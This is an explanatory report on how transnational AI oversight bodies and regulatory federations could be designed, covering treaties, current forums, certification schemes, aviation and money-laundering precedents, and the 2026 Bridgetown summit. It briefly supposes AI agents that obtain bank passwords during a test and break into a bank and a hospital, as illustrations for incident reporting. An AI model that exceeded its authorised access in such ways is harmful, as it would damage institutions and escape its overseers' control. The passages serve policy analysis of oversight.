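# Transnational AI Oversight Bodies and the Role of Civil Society: How Regulatory Federations Could Be Designed and Judged

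## What a transnational AI oversight body is

A transnational AI oversight body is an organisation that sets rules for artificial intelligence in more than one country, checks whether companies and governments follow them, or enforces them. The best-known precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI head Sam Altman have both called for a similar body for the most capable AI models, according to *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), which argues against the idea. Nobody has built such a body, and governments have instead set up separate forums, agreements and expert groups. Most of these discuss or advise and leave enforcement to national authorities.

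Political interest in AI has grown fast. In 2017, three leaders raised concerns about it at the UN General Assembly's annual high-level week. In 2026 the number was 135, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

### Federations, civil society and stakeholders

An oversight body could take the form of a regulatory federation. The term has no settled meaning, but a workable definition is a body of national or regional regulators that keep their own powers but accept some common rules and joint decisions as binding. If regulators in Kenya, Brazil and Norway formed one, each would still inspect and fine companies at home, but it would have to apply a testing standard the members had agreed on and carry out their joint decisions. If the members voted by majority, a regulator would have to carry out even decisions it had opposed.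 Without the duty to follow joint decisions, the body would be a network, in which regulators share information but each decides for itself how to act.

Civil society means organised groups outside government and business: trade unions, consumer groups, community associations, and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Political scientists often use a wider term, "non-state actors", which also includes companies. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, count both Google and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a watchdog group, among the non-state actors that try to shape AI rules. They also cite a survey on autonomous weapons which suggests that AI companies and civil society groups want different things from regulation. So a body that reports wide "non-state participation" may have heard mostly from industry.

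A multistakeholder body brings together governments, companies, civil society and technical experts, unlike an intergovernmental body, whose only members are states. Not all participants necessarily vote. The usual example is ICANN, the non-profit corporation that manages the internet's domain names. A United States agency originally appointed its board. When the US government gave up its link to ICANN, a new scheme made the board accountable to "the stakeholders of the internet". Kerry and colleagues take this as evidence that people outside government can run a global body for a long time. They add that AI raises much broader policy questions than domain names do and needs more involvement from policymakers, which limits how far the example applies to AI.

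### Why national rules may not be enough

The usual case for cross-border oversight rests on harm that crosses borders, companies that can move, and states that compete.

Criminals could use an AI model built in one country to break into hospital computers in another. The second country's regulator has no authority over the developer and may have nobody to send to the hospital. In November 2026, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told reporters that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to Global Issues. Gill said that a few countries build the models, but "the risk can travel anywhere". The figures suggest a shortage of people and equipment as much as a shortage of rules. A common rule might make the developer more careful, but the hospital would still need help restoring its files.

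Companies can also choose where to work. If one country required months of testing before release, a developer could train and release its model from a country that required none. Tallberg and colleagues explain that AI firms operate in many jurisdictions, so rules that stop at a border cover only part of what they do. This is an argument that firms could move, which is weaker than evidence that they have. The European Union's AI Act partly addresses the problem by covering companies that place AI systems on the EU market, wherever they have their offices. A developer that leaves Paris for a country with looser rules must still comply to sell in Paris. A country with a small market has much less leverage, and a law tied to sales may not cover a model that a company builds abroad and keeps for its own use.

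Finally, states may weaken their own rules to keep up with rivals, which is known as a race to the bottom. Imagine a government that requires a human to approve every strike by an autonomous weapon, while its rival has no such requirement. Its generals will point out that the rule slows them down. Both governments might prefer that both follow the rule, but neither wants to follow it alone. Tallberg and colleagues conclude that a level playing field could be in every party's interest. This seems too hopeful for a state that expects to win the race, and they note that military rivalry appears to be more zero-sum than civilian AI, with one side's gain being the other's loss.

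These problems need different remedies. Sending experts to a country after a cyberattack does not slow an arms race, which will slow only if each side can check that the other is keeping its commitments.

### Treaties, signatures and votes

Article 2 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation", so a document called a convention, a pact or an agreement can be a treaty. Some treaties also admit organisations such as the EU. A voluntary commitment is a promise without legal force. Lawyers distinguish hard law from soft law, which includes recommendations, declarations, ethical principles and codes of conduct.

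Governments can agree on soft law quickly, and companies can sign it too. In 2026, 17 states and 10 AI developers endorsed a call issued at a summit that French President Emmanuel Macron hosted. The risk framework that Guterres proposed for the Bridgetown summit in November 2026 is deliberately soft. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", Gill said. Tallberg and colleagues note that texts that began as non-legal documents can acquire considerable strength in practice.

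People often confuse signing a treaty with ratifying it. Ratification is the formal act by which a state accepts a treaty as binding. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains that where a treaty requires ratification, a signature shows only that the state is willing to continue the process, though the state must also refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A treaty enters into force when it "becomes legally binding", in the words of DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, which often requires a minimum number of ratifications.

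The main AI treaty in Europe shows how far apart these steps can be. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from the Council's member states, according to Wahl, in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Since the EU is not a member of the Council, all three required member-state ratifications were still missing. More than two years after opening for signature, the convention did not yet legally bind any of its 21 signatories.

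A state can go further than accepting rules and delegate power, letting another body decide certain matters on its behalf within limits the state has agreed. The EU is the strongest example. Its members have given it the power to make law on many subjects, so it could adopt the AI Act for the whole Union and ratify the Council of Europe convention in its own name. Most international organisations have far less power. A council of member states may run an organisation's budget and working groups without any power to change national law. The phrase "decision-making body" in a founding text does not specify which decisions the body can take or whom they bind.

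Outsiders can also be involved in a decision to different degrees. Some may only attend. Observer status formalizes this as a right to attend and sometimes to speak, but not to vote. Others are consulted, which means the body asks for their views and then decides without them. Only a vote gives outsiders a share in the decision itself. At the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, every government has a seat, while companies, academics, technical experts and civil society may submit written input, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. Civil society groups also actively helped develop the Council of Europe convention, according to European Sources Online's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, but the Council adopted the text.

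Formal rights also do not guarantee participation or influence. Tallberg and colleagues distinguish between whether outsiders have access, whether they use it, and whether they change the resulting rules. Earlier research they cite found that participation depends largely on money, so an NGO with observer status but no travel budget cannot use that status.

### Today's forums

A handful of bodies and meetings make up most of the international landscape:

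- The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly established, is a meeting place where all governments and other stakeholders discuss cooperation on AI.
- The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of experts who assess the evidence about AI.
- The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai; 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), and eight more soon joined.
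- The Council of Europe convention covers the use of AI by public authorities and private actors, and provides for a Conference of the Parties, a meeting of the states that have joined, to follow up on it.
- The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, agreed a set of AI principles in 2019, and its Global Partnership on AI brings governments together to put them into practice.
- The AI summits are a series of high-level meetings that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and moved on to other hosts, including Paris in February 2025.
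- The network of AI safety institutes, which grew out of the Bletchley meeting, links government-backed technical bodies that study and test advanced models.

None of these has authority over the others. Together they form what political scientists call a regime complex, a set of overlapping international arrangements on one subject with no central authority. World trade is the standard contrast, because the World Trade Organization has a central role in it. Tallberg and colleagues applied the label to AI in 2023, when they judged the field heavily decentralised and mostly soft law. They drew on an inventory that listed 166 AI governance initiatives by international organisations and 154 by national authorities between 2015 and 2021. The field has since gained a formal organisation, WAICO, and a treaty, the Council of Europe convention, which still awaits its ratifications, but neither has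 become the field's central authority.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists WAICO's members, which come mainly from Asia, Africa and Latin America. The Council of Europe convention has drawn mostly European states, with a few others such as Japan and Uruguay. Georgia is the only country in both. If its commitments under the two ever conflicted, no AI authority above both could resolve the conflict.

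Research on regime complexes in other fields has found several recurring patterns. Early rules shape later ones, even when circumstances have changed. Negotiators working in parallel produce rules that conflict or don't fit together. States and companies also go forum shopping, taking an issue to the body most likely to give them the result they want. Tallberg and colleagues suggested looking for these patterns in AI governance but did not claim they had already been found there. Kerry and colleagues see a benefit in overlap, because several forums can try different approaches and learn which ones work, and a setback in one does not stop the rest.

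### What a designer has to decide

Anyone who wants to add a body to this landscape, or strengthen one that is already in it, has several decisions to make. They are easiest to take in this order:

1. What should the body do, and what powers does it need for that? A panel that publishes evidence needs experts and a budget. A body that inspects companies needs a legal right of entry, and some state has to grant it.
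2. What structure suits those tasks: a single agency, a federation of regulators, a club of willing states or a looser network? Voting rules belong here, and so does the question of whether one of the existing forums could do the job.
3. Where do NGOs and other civil society groups come in? They might attend, advise or vote, and somebody has to choose them and pay their costs.
4. How will people from different cultures agree on the rules? Members may share a word such as "fairness" and mean different things by it, or disagree on principle and still accept the same test.
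5. Why would states with competing interests join, and why would they stay? The countries whose companies build the most capable models have the most to give up, and a body without them would have little hold over those companies. If they refuse, the designer has to go back to the powers chosen at the start and ask which of them the body can do without.

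## Choosing the body's tasks and the powers they need

Proposals for an AI oversight body usually give it some mix of seven tasks: building scientific consensus, setting standards, evaluating models, collecting incident reports, inspecting sites, enforcing rules and sharing the benefits of AI. Each task needs a different power, and governments give up some powers much more readily than others. A designer who asks for more power than a task needs will lose signatories without any benefit. Making a body responsible for enforcement but only letting it publish reports is just as bad.

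| Task | Least power that makes it work | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | Freedom to choose the evidence and publish findings that governments dislike | Governments soften the findings, or the reports describe models that companies have already replaced |
| Standards | Authority to adopt a common text and revise it quickly | Members endorse the text while their regulators go on applying different rules |
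| Model evaluation | Guaranteed access to models before release, and the right to publish results | Developers choose the tests, or results arrive after release |
| Incident reporting | A duty on members to report, with protection for sensitive details | Journalists learn of serious incidents before the body does |
| Inspection | A right of entry, which the host state has to grant | Inspectors see only the sites that a state has declared |
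| Enforcement | Authority to find that a member falls short, and a duty on the other members to act on the finding under their own laws | Small states pay penalties and large ones get exemptions |
| Sharing benefits | A budget, and authority to buy computing power and access to models | Countries receive access that hardly anyone uses |

### Four institutions in place of one

One organisation could take on all seven tasks, but *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among four institutions, each based on existing bodies. Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that such institutions would oversee.

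- A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts together to assess what advanced AI can do, what harm it could cause and how to reduce the risks. The closest model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Its weak points would be a shortage of research and political pressure on the experts.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help states put them into practice and possibly monitor whether they comply. Its models include the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. States might refuse to join, and its standards could be out of date by the time members agreed on them.
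- A Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would buy or develop advanced AI for countries that the market serves badly. Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries, is one model. An AI system that helps a hospital may also help somebody design a weapon, so wide distribution carries a danger of its own.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models for work on making AI safer, much as physicists share equipment at CERN. It would depend on companies to open their models, and it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them.

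Only the Governance Organization would need authority over states or companies, and only if it monitored compliance. The other three need money, staff and willing partners. That is a good reason to keep the four bodies separate, so that a dispute over inspections wouldn't delay a scientific report or a shipment of chips. Ho and colleagues are not committed to this split, though, and accept that existing organisations could fill some of the roles.

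### Evidence, standards, tests and incident reports

The UN has already built something close to the Commission. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. The journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of Ho's co-authors, co-chair it (UN, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). In June 2026 the panel warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm, through misuse or by acting on its own, according to a UN timeline.

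Any such panel has to decide who approves its text. At the IPCC, governments and scientists go through key documents line by line until they all agree, and every amendment has to fit the underlying scientific report. This makes it hard for governments to disown the result. But the IPCC's recent assessment drew on 14,000 scientific papers, and AI has no research base of that size to protect experts from political pressure. AI also changes faster than the climate does. Ho and colleagues concede that a less formal panel, with less political authority, might work better.

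Standards become outdated for the same reason. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If a standard covers only models that cost more than $100 million to train, a developer could build an equally capable model two years later for about $10 million, and the standard would not apply to it. A standard-setting body therefore needs authority to change such thresholds without asking every member to ratify a new treaty.

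Evaluators need access to a model before its release. If access is voluntary, a developer can refuse it, and has most reason to do so when it expects a bad result. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for a legal requirement that governments test the most advanced models before release. Support from a large AI company is notable, although Microsoft also wants the testing to build on practices industry has already developed. Governments would probably not be the only testers. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) reports that participants in a dialogue on the summits generally agreed on the need for independent evaluators beyond the government-backed safety institutes.

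National institutes could run the tests and accept one another's results if they used the same methods, so none of this requires an international laboratory. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a common testing framework, which the UN panel would help develop.

Incident reporting should include near misses, events that could have done serious harm but did not. For example, an AI agent might obtain a bank's passwords during a test and stop before using them. Reporting near misses lets other people fix a weakness before anyone gets hurt. But the reports embarrass the company, and outsiders may never find out if it keeps quiet, so a voluntary system will miss many near misses. The OECD, whose AI site published *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor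 and a reporting framework under which developers "can participate by submitting a report". A duty to report would go further, but it would have to protect technical details, since a full description of an attack is useful to other attackers.

### Certifying states instead of companies

Enforcement is harder because somebody has to penalize states or companies that break the rules. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to do this through a body with no police or courts of its own. Under this approach, called jurisdictional certification, an International AI Organization (IAIO) would check whether each state regulates AI properly, and national regulators would still deal with the companies. The scheme would cover civilian AI, which the paper defines as all AI except what states build under their direct authority for sensitive purposes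 such as military or intelligence work.

The scheme would work like this:

1. States with leading AI companies set up regulators at home and help other states to do the same.
2. A group of states founds the IAIO, which works with those regulators on minimum standards. In one version, states would have to license the most advanced models, the companies that train them and the large data centres where the training happens. The suggested threshold for a model is 10²⁴ calculations in training, and for a data centre it is 1,000 advanced chips.
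3. The IAIO audits each state. It checks whether the state has put the standards into law and whether its regulator is able to enforce them. A state that cannot afford a technical agency may ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but the state still imposes any penalties.
4. The IAIO certifies the states that pass. It can later withdraw certification from a state that stops enforcing the standards.
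5. Certified states refuse imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They may also refuse to export advanced chips and other AI inputs to those states.
6. After a transition period, the IAIO makes these trade restrictions a condition of certification. A certified state that goes on trading freely with uncertified ones may lose its own certificate.

Suppose a developer in an uncertified country has a model that designs car parts. Certified states would turn away cars with those parts. The carmaker could switch to a model from a certified state or press its own government to seek certification, and the IAIO would only have published a finding.

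Making trade restrictions a condition of certification is a clever way to enforce an agreement. Punishing a state that breaks an agreement usually hurts whoever does it, so each government waits for another to go first. Under this rule the punishment happens by default, and governments would have to work together to avoid it. Trager and colleagues admit that this version is harder to launch than one in which states choose their own trade laws, and they think it could collapse if a few large markets left.

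The import ban would also be hard to enforce, because a customs officer cannot tell from a car part which AI model designed it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and they expect export controls to adapt. The ban would probably work best where the AI is itself the product, such as a chatbot or a coding service, and worst for ordinary goods made with its help.

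The scheme also depends heavily on the honesty of national regulators. Keeping international inspectors out of the leading companies protects trade secrets, which the states that host those companies would like, but those states also gain most from lenient regulation. Hans Blix, when he headed the IAEA, compared outside inspection to an elevator company's regular checks and remarked that a notice signed by the owner of the house might carry less weight. An audit of the regulator is meant to solve this, but it can succeed only if the auditors see enough of the regulator's work on individual companies to judge its quality, and that work contains some of the trade secrets.

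### Aviation audits and the money-laundering grey list

A similar arrangement already works for aircraft. ICAO audits governments' systems for overseeing aviation and publishes how far each one complies with its standards. It cannot ground a plane, but the United States Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can bar a country's airlines if it finds the country's oversight falls below ICAO standards. China and the EU have related policies. A government that wants its airlines to fly to the largest markets therefore has to meet at least some of the standards. Governments that fall short can get help. After ICAO's 2016 audit of the Kyrgyz Republic, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained staff there, and the country resolved its safety problem.

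Aviation is easier to regulate internationally than AI. An aircraft has to land, which gives the destination country a chance to refuse it, whereas someone in Nairobi can use a model in California without any border check. Trager and colleagues also point out that the major powers have broadly similar interests in aviation and different ones in AI. Even so, the United States does not rely on ICAO alone, because the FAA makes its own assessments of other countries. A leading AI state would probably demand the same right. If several states did so, a small country could pass the international audit and still fail the American one.

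Money is in one way a closer comparison because, like software, it crosses borders electronically. FATF, which the G7 countries created with the European Commission and eight other governments, assesses how well countries fight money laundering and terrorist financing. It publishes a black list of countries that are not cooperating and calls on other states to take countermeasures against them. It also publishes a grey list of countries that have agreed to fix serious weaknesses, which places no formal restriction on their transactions. Banks may still drop customers in a grey-listed country because the extra checks cost money, and investors may treat the listing as a warning.

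Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimated that grey-listing cuts a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average, or $760 million for a country with a quarterly GDP of $10 billion. They used quarterly data from 2000 to 2017 on 89 countries, most of them emerging or developing, and chose their control variables from a long list with a statistical method called lasso. In separate estimates, direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9%, and other investment, which includes bank loans, by 3.6%.

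The IMF figure is probably near the top of the plausible range. Some earlier studies found little or no effect. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, put the fall in inflows at 1.3–2.6% of quarterly GDP. It tried to separate the effect of the listing itself from what banks and investors had already done while FATF was evaluating the country, which may explain part of the difference. It also found that only 40–70% of the effect reversed when a country left the list, possibly because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

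Even the lower estimate is a serious cost for a list with no legal force of its own. Lagarda and Verastegui say their results do not measure whether the list reduces money laundering, and they cite research arguing that listing can trap developing economies in cycles of superficial compliance. An AI body could fail in the same way. A government might pass the model law, hire a regulator and get off the list while developers went on training models as before. The audit would have to examine how the regulator handles actual cases. FATF tries to do this by assessing countries against 11 outcomes as well as checking their laws.

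The cost also falls unevenly. Lagarda and Verastegui found it concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital. Barbados, which hosted the UN's AI safety summit in November 2026, was on the grey list in February 2021. An AI list built the same way would probably hurt a small country that buys AI far more than it would hurt the United States or China.

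### The IAEA's two jobs

The IAEA, which Guterres and Altman have both cited as a model, promotes nuclear technology and polices it. Its statute requires it to spread the peaceful uses of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that states do not use its help for military purposes.

These jobs support each other up to a point. A state that wants help with reactors or cancer treatment has a reason to let inspectors in. But some of the knowledge used in a civilian programme also helps a state build a weapon, and Trager and colleagues cite research suggesting that states have used the IAEA to discover technological secrets. An agency that has helped a country build its nuclear industry may also be slow to suspect it. After the Gulf War of 1991, secret nuclear sites were revealed in Iraq, which the IAEA had been inspecting. Inspections at the time concentrated on sites that states had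 declared, so this failure doesn't show that promotion made the inspectors lenient. In response, the agency began to consider intelligence from national governments, limiting access to a few staff and punishing leaks.

The conflict would be sharper for AI, because a body that distributed capable models would be spreading the technology it was supposed to police. Ho and colleagues avoid this by giving distribution to the Collaborative and monitoring to the Governance Organization. But they also suggest rewarding states that accept stricter rules with access to the Collaborative's technology, which links the two jobs again. Trager and colleagues leave the choice open. A designer could give each job its own staff and budget and use certification to determine who qualifies for access, so that the people who judge a state's compliance have no distribution targets to meet.

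AI is also harder to inspect than nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh uranium and seal its container, but a trained model is a file that a thief can copy while leaving the original in place. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so a stolen copy could be used in many places that lack the computing power to train one. A nuclear inspector can also learn a good deal by measuring quantities, while someone checking an AI model for safety may need to see how the company trained it, which is information that rival companies and governments want. Trager and colleagues think that leaks would be likely if an international body examined the most advanced companies directly. They suggest that a state could sometimes recommend a standard without giving its technical reasons, but other states would have less reason to trust the standard.

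Large training runs are the easiest AI activity to check. They need many specialised chips, whose supply chain is concentrated in a few countries, so inspectors could trace the chips and look for big data centres. Ho and colleagues hope that automated monitoring might one day allow closer checks on a training run without exposing its secrets. Inspectors would still learn little about what people did with the model afterwards.

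Inspectors also need someone to act on what they find. The IAEA can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. Trager and colleagues consider this too political and too slow for AI. They also note that inspections under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty verify only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons. Copying that arrangement for AI would exempt the leading developers, whose models are the main reason for inspections.

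A body can begin with milder powers. States could first report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change, then accept audits of their regulators, and finally accept inspections of data centres. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to get harder as oversight becomes more intrusive, and states have never agreed on a verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention.

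### What Bridgetown asked for and what it produced

The UN and Barbados held their Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. More than 250 people from governments, companies, AI safety institutes, universities and civil society attended, according to the Chinese-language news report *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026).

At the summit, Guterres called on UN member states to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists what it would contain: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that need help applying these measures. Guterres wanted states to develop the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral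 framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) and Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another.

The summit produced much less than this. In the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, it asked governments, companies, foundations and financial institutions to put more money into AI capacity in the Global South, Xinhua reports. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI, to give every country a basic level of computing power. They urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister Lulu Ranne linked this to an appeal by the Finnish president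 and the Norwegian prime minister, which she said the summit had heeded.

The risk framework is still a proposal, and a call to begin discussions does not give anyone the right to evaluate a model or oblige anyone to report an incident. One year is a short time for all UN members to negotiate even a voluntary text. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so someone else will have to hold governments to the deadline.

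The Call to Action dealt most directly with sharing benefits, which requires money from rich countries but takes no authority away from anyone. Guterres has also proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building. Money for chips will not be enough. Ho and colleagues warn that countries also need training, infrastructure and local businesses that can use the technology. Some of this spending could also improve safety. The UN's scientific panel has found that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A team in Barbados that tested models in the local creole could find failures that a developer in California had missed.

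French President Emmanuel Macron came close to proposing jurisdictional certification in a video message to the summit. He said companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security to get access to markets. By then, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call, according to allAfrica. Trager's scheme would also make market access conditional, but the company's home state would have to pass an audit, which is much harder than signing a statement.

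### One model, three countries

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at the summit that an AI lab should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the lab's models in an emergency.

Imagine that a company in state A sells an AI agent for office work. During a test in March, the company's engineers see the agent break into a computer, and they tell nobody outside the company. On 1 June, criminals use the agent to break into a bank in state B by the same method. On 10 June, they use that method against a hospital in state C.

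Suppose the three states belong to a body with only advisory powers. Its experts may have warned about agents like this one and recommended a test for them, but A's regulator was free to ignore the advice. After 1 June the body can send specialists to help the bank if B asks. B has no duty to tell the body what happened, and C may hear nothing before its hospital goes offline. Months later the body can publish a study of both attacks, based on whatever the company is willing to share.

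With reporting powers, the body could have helped much earlier. The company would have had to tell A's regulator about the test in March, and the regulator would have had to pass the report on, giving the bank more than two months to fix the weakness. Even if the bank had done nothing, B would have had to report the attack within, say, three days, leaving C's hospital almost a week to protect itself. The body still could not have made the company change the agent or pay for the damage. A company that expected trouble might also have hidden the March test, so a reporting duty works better if A's regulator can demand records and punish concealment.

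Binding powers would let the members decide together that A's regulator must order the company to suspend the agent until it is safe. The voting rules would determine how easily they could do this over A's objection. The members could also agree in advance that developers must pay for certain kinds of damage, and pass laws that let the bank and the hospital claim compensation in A's courts. If A refused to act, the body could withdraw A's certification, and the other members would restrict imports of A's AI.

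Some problems would remain. If the company had published the model for anyone to download, a suspension would not remove the criminals' copy. If A had never joined the body, the other members could close their own markets to its AI but could not give orders to its regulator. B could use Mottley's kill switch to cut off its own residents, but the criminals could keep using the agent from another country. Trade restrictions would take months to have an effect, while the attack on the hospital might be over in an afternoon. For B and C, fast reporting would matter most in the first days. Binding powers would become more important afterwards, when B and C wanted the company to repair the agent and pay for the damage.

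## Choosing the structure: a single agency, a federation of regulators, a club or a network

Governments could give the same power to very different organisations. If they agree that somebody should be able to order the suspension of a dangerous AI model, they could give that power to one world agency, to national regulators deciding by vote, or to a small group of states acting together. They could also leave it with each national regulator and promise only to keep one another informed.

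### Four structures and the best case for each

A single agency sets or checks the rules for all its members from one secretariat. The best argument for it is authority. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked for lessons in the history of other international bodies, and their main example of a powerful one is the World Trade Organization (WTO). Negotiators of environmental treaties have left out trade measures for fear of clashing with WTO rules. One agency is also easier to follow than a dozen, because a small government, or an NGO with two employees, can usually manage one set of meetings.

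A federation of regulators makes joint decisions that bind its members, so it can correct a regulator that is lenient with its own country's companies, without sending foreign inspectors into those companies. It also lets the officials who will apply a rule help write it. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020) explain in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution* that people who are influential at home often refuse to accept the result of an international negotiation if they had no say in it, and the rule then fails when their country tries to apply it.

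A club admits only states that already agree on much, and gives them benefits that outsiders do not get. It can move faster than a larger group. Cihon and colleagues show how talks slow down as more states join by comparing two rounds of trade negotiations. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to negotiate a 26% tariff cut, while the round that began in 1986 took 91 months to bring 125 parties to a 38% cut, though it also covered many more subjects. Kerry and colleagues expect like-minded alliances to achieve the deepest cooperation on AI, because larger groups have less common ground.

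A club might be made up of neighbouring countries. Louisa Tomar of the Center for International Private Enterprise argued in Diplomatic Courier in April 2026 that regional bodies such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) are better placed than global talks to build trust and lower the cost of following the rules. The article is an opinion piece and offers no measurements to support this claim. Tomar also wants regional rules mainly to create markets, which is a different aim from restraining a frontier developer on another continent.

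A network of regulators, testing institutes and expert groups needs no treaty and leaves all decisions to its members, so it can start at once.

Real bodies often combine these structures. The EU's privacy regulators, for example, form a federation inside a club of states.

### Two plans for a central organisation

Erdélyi and Goldsmith want one lead agency but would build it slowly. Their International Artificial Intelligence Organization would begin with far less power than the certifying body of the same name that Trager and colleagues later proposed.

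Erdélyi and Goldsmith ask how "hard" the agency's rules should be. Hard law, in their sense, is binding, is precise or can be made so, and lets a third party interpret and enforce it. AI favours hard law because violations would be difficult to detect and a state that cheated could gain a lot, so members would want strong common enforcement. But states are reluctant to give up authority over a technology with military uses, and nobody knows yet which rules AI will need. They conclude that the agency should start in a neutral country as an informal organisation of governments that issues recommendations, guidelines and standards. Its members could give it binding powers later.

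The plan would produce real oversight only if the soft rules eventually became binding. Its precedent is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which took nearly five decades to become the WTO. According to the plan, many informal bodies also stay informal and work well that way. A designer who expects serious harm from AI within a few years can't rely on this route.

By 2020, Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought it would be counterproductive to create a new organisation if an existing body could take the lead. They named four candidates: the OECD's AI observatory, UNESCO, a roundtable held in Dubai, and the Global Partnership on AI. None of them has become the lead agency. Erdélyi and Goldsmith also wanted governments to start cooperating before they had written diverging national policies. It is too late for the EU to do this because it already has its AI Act.

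*Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (Bayer, 2025) gives the central body a much smaller job. It proposes that the EU launch an organisation to deal only with catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Privacy, bias and market regulation would stay out because Bayer thinks global agreement on them is out of reach. States, companies, researchers and civil society would have equal representation. States could veto the founding standards but not technical enforcement. A rapid-response unit and a scientific crisis board could meet within hours.

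Bayer's most original idea is that the organisation would enforce its rules by licensing the application programming interfaces (APIs) of high-risk models. Customers usually reach a powerful model through an API, which carries their software's requests to the computers running the model. If a company broke the rules, the organisation could strike its API off the register, revoke access keys or publish the company's name. Licensed APIs would have their own internet domain, ".aiapi", so that customers could recognise them.

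This could work much faster than a trade ban. If criminals were using an office agent to break into banks, closing its API might stop them the same afternoon. But the company that runs the model or the firm that hosts it has to close the API. If both refuse, removal from the register hurts them only as much as customers care about it. Bayer lists other ways around the scheme, including unregistered APIs, copies of licensed ones and closed systems. People can also use a downloadable model without an API. Governments could close some of these gaps by making the licence compulsory, but then the scheme would depend on the state coercion that Bayer hopes to avoid.

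Bayer chooses the EU as founder because it is more neutral than the United States or China. The US government may disagree, given how often European regulators have fined American companies.

### Networks and federal designs

Kerry and colleagues think it is too early to centralise AI oversight. They want a "network of networks" modelled on the internet, where traffic can take another path if one fails. For hard problems, they suggest starting with the few states that matter most, then adding others in stages. On military AI, for instance, they see no prospect of a broad agreement until the United States and China have reached their own.

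They concede that the internet is also a warning. Its networks have helped spread harmful information, and engineers have had to add security and privacy protections later. Postponing safety in an AI network would repeat that mistake.

Overlap also helps more with testing than with bans. If three institutes test a model and one misses a flaw, the other two may find it. But a ban is only as effective as the rules in the least strict country, because developers can move there. A network therefore suits the sharing of evidence, test methods and incident reports, but is poorly suited to stopping something that every country has to stop.

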